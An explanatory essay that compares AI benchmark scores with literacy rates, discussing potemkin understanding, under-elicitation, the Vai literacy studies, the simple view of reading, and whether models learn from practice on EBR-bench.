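The study's biggest weakness is that it didn't test people. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, much as Yasukova's pupils passed a reading check without understanding what they read. The post still suggests that people who knew the definitions would probably make fewer mistakes than the models did.

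Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make. These examples may well show that some of the models' errors are unlike human ones, but they can't show how many errors people would make on the whole test. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for a general bias of this kind, in which researchers compare machines with an inflated idea of what humans can do.

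The post also criticises the doubling and the psychology questions, which used 40 texts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Behavioural scientists labelled the texts, but whether an anonymous Reddit post shows a particular bias can be a matter of opinion, so some of the model answers marked wrong may have been reasonable disagreements.

The objection to the doubling is partly right, because a reader could easily take 0.55 to mean that 55% of the answers were wrong. But the study doubled only the classification rate, and the post halves the rates for all three tasks, so the post's figure of 20% for the other two is too low.

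Mancoridis and colleagues also measured potemkins automatically. A model that had answered a benchmark question correctly wrote five related questions, answered them and then graded its own answers. The overall potemkin rate was 0.62, which means that models disagreed with their own answers in about 31% of cases. They call this rate a lower bound because the method misses mistakes that a model wrongly marks as correct.

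In one case, Claude correctly stated that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question in which one person's father's grandfather was the brother of another person's mother's grandfather. It correctly answered "third cousins", but then rejected the answer. This is inconsistent, but a person who knew what a second cousin was might easily make the same mistake.

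Nobody appears to have repeated the study with 2026 models, so the rates describe models that are now nearly two years old or older. The best current models would probably do much better on these concepts, but it would be useful to know whether they are still better at defining them than at using them.

### Competence and performance

Noam Chomsky introduced an older distinction to linguistics, between competence (what someone knows) and performance (what they do with that knowledge on a particular occasion). A native English speaker may accidentally say "I swimmed yesterday", or lose track of a sentence with several nested clauses. Neither mistake shows that the speaker doesn't know English grammar, because tiredness or limited memory can cause either one.

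Mahowald and colleagues say they don't use "competence" in Chomsky's sense, because competence is often hard to separate from performance in both people and models. In the comparison with literacy, functional competence means getting real tasks done, which is closer to what Chomsky would call performance.

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that researchers should apply Chomsky's distinction to machines, as psychologists already do with infants and animals. For example, babies seem to expect objects to fall, because they stare longer at an object that appears to float without support than at one resting on a surface. They still drop their toys, apparently because they can't control their hands well.

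Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers taught sign language to one named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

In AI testing, the equivalent problem is under-elicitation, where a test shows less than a model can do. This can happen because the instructions are unclear, the time is too short, or the scaffold lacks a necessary tool, as in the first round of the Remote Labor Index.

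A model can seem to lack an ability because of how a test question is asked. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) tested models' grammar in two ways, by comparing the probabilities they gave to sentences and by asking them about the sentences directly. In the languages with the most training data, the smallest Gemma 3 model scored 47 percentage points higher on the probability comparison than on the direct questions, and the largest scored 7 points higher. These models had not been trained to follow instructions, so direct questions put them at a particular disadvantage.

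People can excuse any failure as under-elicitation by claiming that a better prompt would have worked. That claim is worth taking seriously when someone can test it by making a specific change.

### Hollow explanations or unused skills?

When a model explains a rule and then breaks it, the explanation may have been hollow, a fluent repetition of text about the rule with no ability behind it. Or the model may have the skill but fail to use it under some conditions. Several tests can help to tell these apart:

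| Test | If the explanation is hollow | If the skill is present but unevenly used |
|---|---|---|
| Remind the model of what it has already said | It still fails | It does much better |
| Ask it to check its own work | It accepts the mistake | It finds the mistake |
| Repeat the task several times | It nearly always fails | It sometimes succeeds |
| Have software carry out the method it described | The result is wrong | The result is right |

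Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tried the first of these tests in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*. Their questions are about short stories in which someone lacks some information. In an invented example, a carton of milk has gone sour, and Anna takes it to the till without opening it. One question would be whether Anna knows the milk is sour, and another whether she will pay for it or complain.

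Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, answered 99.4% of the questions about what people knew correctly, but only 28.9% of those about what they would do. Saxena and colleagues tried several kinds of help:

| Help given to Llama-3.1-8B | Correct predictions of behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 28.9% |
| Brief training on an answered question from a similar story | 37.1% |
| A reminder about the character's state of mind | 63.2% |
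| An answered question from a similar story in the prompt | 66.0% |
| The reminder and the brief training | 69.7% |

The large improvement from the reminder is the most informative result, because the reminder gave Llama information it could already work out almost perfectly. This suggests that Llama often failed to use what it knew. Improvement after an answered question is weaker evidence of this, since the answer may give the model new information.

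But each question had only two answers, so guessing would have been right half the time. Without the reminder, Llama did much worse than that, presumably because it tended to predict what people would do if they knew everything the reader knew. With the reminder, it did only 13 points better than guessing. Llama still seems to have lacked part of the skill, or the reminder was not enough to get it to use the skill.

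The help was also narrow. Llama's score for judging whether behaviour was reasonable fell from 26.2% to 14.0% when it was given the same answered question that improved predictions of behaviour. Saxena and colleagues tested only three fairly small models, and they caution that a remaining error does not prove that a model lacks an ability.

Self-checking gives mixed results. GPT-4o correctly identified that its poem didn't rhyme, which suggests its grasp of rhyme was better than the poem showed. Mancoridis and colleagues tested self-checking more widely by having models produce examples and non-examples of a concept and then classify them. GPT-4o's classifications contradicted what it had produced about 32% of the time. For OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before answering, the rate was less than 2%.

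A model's answers can also be consistent but wrong. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself less often than DeepSeek-V3, but it was about equally bad at producing examples and worse at editing them. Consistent mistakes like these suggest a misunderstanding rather than a skill that the model applies inconsistently.

The evidence from software is more favourable to the models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a "knowing-doing gap" in which a model writes a correct procedure but makes mistakes when it carries it out. If an ordinary program can run the same procedure and get the right answer, the model produced more than the form of an explanation. People who know how to do long division have the same difficulty when they try to do it in their heads.

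Newer models sometimes have the right answer but don't commit to it. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) examined decisions about cancer treatment and found that models sometimes identified a correct option in their reasoning but then asked for more information or listed several treatments without choosing one. The rate ranged from 3.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 9.1% for Qwen 3.6-Plus. Gemini's rate was low partly because it committed to a treatment more readily, but it was often wrong.

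An agent can also fail to act well on a correct diagnosis for a simpler reason. In *STOCKTAKE* (2026), agents managing a simulated stock of goods sometimes identified a supply problem and still ran out. They ran out more often in weeks when they had identified the problem than in weeks when they had missed it, probably because the worst shortages were the easiest to notice. They also sometimes ran out because of orders placed weeks earlier, when they may not yet have known about the problem.

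Both explanations are therefore right about some failures. In many of the clearest recent cases, models have a skill but don't use it, and better prompts, tools or training can often fix this. Until then, the user has to know when a model needs help. Saxena and colleagues could give Llama a useful reminder because they already knew which fact it would fail to use.

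## Where does the comparison with literacy hold, and where does it fail?

The comparison with literacy explains well why a high score can mislead, but it describes poorly what AI models can do. In both cases, an easy measurement is used in place of a difficult one, and skills depend on where people or models have practised them. But adults who can't use a demanding text fail at something harder than what the literacy rate measures, whereas a model can solve a famous mathematical problem and then fail at a task many office workers do every week. Literacy rates and benchmark percentages also count different things, and models change much faster than populations do.

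### A cheap measure in place of a costly one

Asking someone in a census whether they can read takes a few seconds, while testing them, as PIAAC does, takes far longer. AI evaluations also vary in how much effort they take. A program can grade thousands of exam answers in minutes, but Epoch's staff had to judge the models' work themselves, which Hong and colleagues say takes more effort than most standard benchmarks require.

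Literacy rates and benchmark scores both become less useful near the top of their range. When half of a country's adults can't read, the literacy rate can show which regions most need schools. At 99%, it can't distinguish Japan from Italy, just as a saturated benchmark can't distinguish the leading models.

In one respect a benchmark is much better than a literacy rate, because the model has to do the tasks. A census usually asks people whether they can read and write, without testing them.

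Training for a test can make it a less reliable measure of ability, in literacy as well as in AI. Hong and colleagues compare some AI training to teaching a high school student to the SAT, an American college admission test. Nobody trains for a census question, so the closer parallel in literacy is the reading-aloud check that Yasukova criticised. Some of the gain in score usually still reflects real improvement. Students who cram for the SAT learn some algebra, and a model trained on problems similar to those in a benchmark probably gets better at programming, though by less than its score suggests.

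### Literacy without schools

The best evidence that literacy skills depend on their setting comes from the Vai, a people in north-west Liberia who invented a script for their own language about 150 years before psychologists studied its effects. Between 20% and 25% of Vai men could read and write it. They learned it from one another, without schools or professional teachers, so researchers could separate the effects of literacy and schooling, which earlier studies had mixed together.

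Scribner and Cole describe their method in *Literacy without Schooling* (1978). Their book *The Psychology of Literacy* followed in 1981 and drew on fieldwork from 1973 to 1978, according to Spinuzzi's *Reading :: The Psychology of Literacy* (2018).

They first gave questionnaires and tests to more than 700 adults. The tests included sorting things into groups and verbal reasoning, both of which other psychologists had expected literacy to improve. People with more schooling did better, but people who could read Vai did not do significantly better than those who couldn't read at all.

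Scribner and Cole then tested whether literacy helps people analyse language, for example by explaining what is wrong with an ungrammatical sentence. Vai readers did slightly better on some of these tasks, but someone who did well on one task was hardly more likely to do well on another.

After a year they changed their approach and watched what people used the script for. Vai readers wrote and received between one and forty letters a month. They also recorded gifts at funerals and kept business accounts. Scribner and Cole designed new tasks that seemed to need the same skills:

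| Task | Similar everyday use | Did Vai readers do better? |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a board game to someone who doesn't know it | Writing letters to people far away | Yes, by a wide margin |
| Understanding speech broken into syllables | Reading a script with no spaces between words | Yes, if they were advanced readers |
| Understanding speech broken into words | None | No |

The skills carried over to tasks without pen and paper. Vai readers explained the game better both in person and in a dictated letter, and they almost always began by saying what sort of game it was. Vai letter writers similarly begin by telling the recipient what to expect. The listening result also makes sense, because Vai readers have to say strings of syllables aloud, trying different tones and vowel lengths, until the syllables form words.

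Men who knew the script were better at explaining things but did no better on the general tests, and practice accounts for this more easily than prior ability does. Scribner and Cole did not decide who learned the script, so men who were already good at explaining things may have been more likely to learn it. But such men would probably also have done better on at least some of the general tests.

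The findings on Vai readers support the comparison with AI, since a model trained mostly on tasks that software can grade may also do best on tasks of that kind. But unlike the Vai readers, AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In Liberia, only people who had been to school performed consistently across the general tests.

Scribner and Cole attributed this to school, which gives people a lot of practice in treating each problem as an example of a general type. They did not assume that people would apply the habit outside school. AI models look more like these schooled adults, who did consistently well on tests but might not do as well elsewhere.

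Scribner and Cole also expected specific skills to become hard to distinguish from general ability once people used writing for enough different purposes. Developers now train models on a very wide range of tasks, so the Vai findings may describe future models less well.

### Is there one literacy or many?

Street (2003), in *What's "new" in New Literacy Studies?*, goes further than Scribner and Cole and questions whether literacy is a single thing at all. Street contrasts two ways of thinking about it:

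- The **autonomous model** treats literacy as a neutral skill that improves people's thinking, income and citizenship by itself, whatever their circumstances.
- The **ideological model** treats literacy as a social practice. What counts as literacy, and what people gain from it, depends on a particular school, job market or culture and on who has power there.

People who treat a benchmark score as a measure of ability that is equally useful in every workplace make the assumption that Street criticises in the autonomous model. Epoch's 65% result, for example, partly reflects Epoch's own taste in charts and research. A newspaper with a different house style might have marked the same work higher or lower.

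Street's argument also complicates the comparison. If literacy varies with its setting, PIAAC measures only one version of it, not the true level of functional literacy that the literacy rate misses. Likewise, an AI model would have no single level of functional competence, only a record of which people in which jobs could use its work.

Deborah Brandt and Katie Clinton object that research in Street's tradition sometimes exaggerates the influence of local settings. They argue that most of the forms of reading and writing people use come from elsewhere. Street accepts much of this but replies that people adapt what they receive, as villagers in New Guinea did with the literacy practices missionaries brought.

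Both views of literacy are partly right about AI. Thousands of offices use the same model, and its ability to fix a common programming error is useful in nearly all of them. Whether a report it writes is good enough depends much more on who asked for it.

### A floor for readers, a ceiling for models

The comparison fails most clearly on the order in which people and models acquire abilities. In 1986 Gough and Tunmer, in *Decoding, Reading, and Reading Disability*, proposed what they called a simple view of reading:

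R = D × C

- R is reading comprehension.
- D is decoding, the ability to recognise written words quickly and accurately.
- C is linguistic comprehension, the ability to understand the same language when someone speaks it.

Decoding and comprehension scores each run from 0 (no ability) to 1 (perfect ability), and multiplying them gives the reading score. Someone with a decoding score of 0.9 and a comprehension score of 0.5 would have a reading score of 0.45. If either score is zero, the reading score is zero. A five-year-old who speaks fluently but can't decode written words can't read, and neither can an adult who pronounces written Italian perfectly without understanding it.

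Some children come close to the second case. Gough and Tunmer discuss a study of 12 children with hyperlexia, who decoded unusually well but did not have unusually good comprehension. Their average age was 8.2 years, but they understood written text about as well as a typical child of 6.3 and speech about as well as a child of 6.0. This fits the formula, under which a child who decodes perfectly should understand text exactly as well as speech.

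In *The Simple View of Reading*, Hoover and Gough tested the formula on bilingual English-Spanish children in Texas. Multiplying the two abilities predicted reading comprehension better than adding them. The advantage is hard to detect in many other studies because adding already predicts comprehension very well. The comparison with AI depends only on the much safer claim that people can't read without decoding, not on the exact formula.

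Technical literacy is therefore necessary for functional literacy, but someone can have it and still be far from functionally literate. So 99% of a country's adults may be able to read a simple statement even though about half can't cope with a dense text.

Hard benchmarks are closer to a ceiling, because they test things that few or no people can do. In October 2026 OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its AI had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how waves focus. The proof covers every dimension. According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* ("OpenAI announces three major scientific breakthroughs"), mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, and the new proof depends on an equation that the AI constructed for it. A proof-checking program has confirmed the result.

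In the same month, Epoch found that Fable 5.1 had made a graphic too crowded to read easily. The work of GPT-6 Astra, a different company's model, did not meet Epoch's standard either.

| | Can do | Can't do | Would this be surprising in a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many adults | Read a short simple statement | Use a long, dense text | No |
| The best AI models | Prove an open theorem | Reliably make a graphic that suits a particular office | Somewhat |

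The literacy comparison suggests that models have learned the basics but still lack advanced skills. A manager who believed this would give a model the simple jobs and keep the difficult ones for people, when the opposite could easily work better.

A defender of the comparison could reply that the graphic only looks easy. Epoch's designers know their readers, their house style and what to leave out, and a brilliant mathematician from outside might also produce something they would reject. This is a good reply, and it suggests another way to rescue the comparison. Perhaps usable work also depends on two factors multiplied together, general capability and knowledge of the setting. A model with 0.98 for capability and 0.6 for knowledge would score 0.59. Perfect capability would raise that only to 0.60, but raising knowledge to 0.8 with capability still at 0.98 would give 0.78.

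Nobody appears to have tested such a formula on AI models, so it only illustrates how scores could rise without much effect on real work. It also changes the comparison with literacy, because a high benchmark score would be one ingredient of good work rather than a low standard that almost everyone meets.

People still have work to do even on the mathematical results. OpenAI describes its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to try to understand them. The proof meets a standard that software can check, but mathematicians also want to know why it works and what else they can do with the method.

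One similarity comes from Hoover and Gough. If someone can't follow a contract even when another person reads it aloud, the problem is not reading, and reading lessons alone won't solve it. Some adults who do badly in literacy surveys may have this problem. Models that understand their instructions but still produce unusable work also need something other than better reading.

### People on one side, tasks on the other

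A literacy rate is the share of people who can do one easy task, while a benchmark score is the share of tasks that one model can do. In a grid with a row for every person or model and a column for every task, the literacy rate summarizes a single column and the benchmark score summarizes a single row.

The same percentage therefore supports different predictions. The table compares a model that scores 99% on a test with an adult chosen at random from a country with 99% literacy. Suppose that literate adults can read every short simple statement and other adults can't read any, and that the model's new tasks are a random selection of the same kind as the test's.

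| Number of new tasks | Chance that the adult does all of them | Chance that the model does all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 99% | 90% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% |

The adult's chance of success stays the same over many statements because the same 1% of people account for all the failures. We can expect someone who has read one statement to read the next hundred. The model fails on 1% of tasks, so anyone who uses it often enough will see it fail.

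The failures also have different remedies. A man who can't read a letter can show it to a neighbour, who can almost certainly read it if 99% of adults are literate. If a model always fails at a certain kind of task, running a second copy won't help, and everyone who gives it that task will have the same problem. But a fix by the developers can reach all those users at once, whereas a million people who can't read each have to learn.

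This mismatch also affects the less flattering numbers. The finding that about half of Russian adults fall short of Level 3 is about a population, some of whom read extremely well, while Epoch's 65% is the share of the work that two particular models did properly. Comparing these figures therefore can't show that the models are more competent than Russian adults.

A fairer comparison would put one model's score beside one person's score on the same test, although a scale built for people may not work for models.

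### Learning on the job

A new employee whose first chart is too crowded will usually make a better one after feedback and a few weeks of practice. Epoch's EBR-bench tests whether AI models can improve in a similar way by having them repeatedly play part of *Earthborne Rangers*, a fairly obscure board game about exploring a wilderness. One playthrough takes an experienced player two to four hours, and players can complete up to 21 objectives.

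Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports that three leading models at the time of the test's launch in July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs. The models had the rules, could take notes and knew that only the final fifth of their playthroughs would count. An expert human had completed 20 objectives, far more than any of the models. Newer models did better than older ones only because they started with higher scores.

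The models kept making the same tactical mistakes. Damage in this game, called fatigue, removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty:

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 0.6 | about 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | about 8 |
| Random play | 3.5 | about 5 |

They also tried few of the possible decks, although the best deck may allow a score twice as high as the worst. Tactical and strategic advice from an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives. A more detailed guide that Epoch wrote later helped more.

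This result was out of date within months. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that by October, in one version of the experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, while other leading models gained two or three. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, the best models have also scored above the median human on average. Epoch recruited 15 people to play the same version of the game and included 13 of them in the results.

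GPT-6 Astra's first results were even higher. It got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card, according to Epoch AI's staff profile *Benjamin Ou*. The best human player had used the card too, so this was a legitimate discovery. Epoch banned the card anyway because it let players avoid most of the planning the test was supposed to measure. GPT-6 Astra's published score comes from the version without the card.

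EBR-bench may still underestimate how well models can learn. Generality Labs, which Epoch hired to audit the benchmark, criticised how it handles the models' notes and memory. Epoch accepted that a different design could bring out more learning but chose to keep the setup simple. Results on ARC-AGI-3 are also more favourable to models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that a leading model generally needs about as many actions as a person once it has worked out the rules of an unfamiliar environment.

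Models can therefore now learn from experience within a task, although they may learn less than a good employee would over several weeks. In EBR-bench, they retain what they learn only through notes and summaries. If an office loses the notes, the model has to start again, but if it keeps them, it can give them to every copy of the model at once, which it can't do with an employee's experience.

The larger difference is how fast the next generation improves. In most PIAAC countries, literacy stayed about the same or fell over roughly a decade, but the record score on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixfold in less than eight months. A claim about what AI models can't do therefore needs a date, since it can become outdated much sooner than a survey of adult reading.

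### A ladder or a jagged edge?

PIAAC's levels form a ladder. Someone who regularly answers the hardest questions will very rarely fail the easiest.

Mollick instead describes AI as "jagged", meaning that a model can be far better than people at one part of a task and far worse at another. He asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model built a website with material on all 35 major works on the reading list. Mollick found no major errors and thinks the work would have taken people months.

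The first version was accurate but boring. The next was a children's game in which the reader rang bells. The model also explained the rhythm and wording of poems with great confidence, without taking into account what Auden himself had written about them. It fixed each problem within minutes, but Mollick had to point out every one. He isn't sure whether to blame the model's weaknesses, his own instructions or a difference in taste.

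This performance is hard to place on proficiency levels like PIAAC's. A person capable of the research would normally notice that the website was dull, or at least ask a friend to try it. The models that could define a concept but not apply it, a failure called "potemkin understanding", had a similar problem on a smaller scale.

Models can be uneven even within one field. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that in early October OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open mathematical problems it had given a model. The model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 234. This is an extraordinary achievement, but the solved problems are only about 6% of those it attempted. They include some of the most important on the list, so the model did not simply solve the easy ones.

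The best evidence that models' abilities can be ranked on a single scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers 264 models and uses 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Models with higher values on the index usually do better on most benchmarks. If each model had its own unrelated strengths, such a scale would be almost useless.

Both pictures can be right, because models may share a ladder whose rungs are in a different order from ours. This invented example shows how:

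| Task | Difficulty for people | Older model | Newer model | Newest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a news article | Easy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prove a difficult theorem | Very hard | No | Yes | Yes |
| Make a clear graphic for a particular office | Moderate | No | No | Yes |

If each model could do everything its predecessor could and one thing more, a single number would rank them perfectly. But a newer model that could prove a theorem and not make a graphic would still look uneven to us. People would look just as uneven on a scale built around computers' abilities, since almost anyone can recognise a friend's face but few can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads.

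Reading skills build on one another, so a teacher who hears a pupil explain a difficult chapter doesn't need to check whether the pupil can read a shopping list. A model's skills don't reliably build in this way, so someone who wants it to make graphics has to test it on graphics, even if it has proved many theorems.
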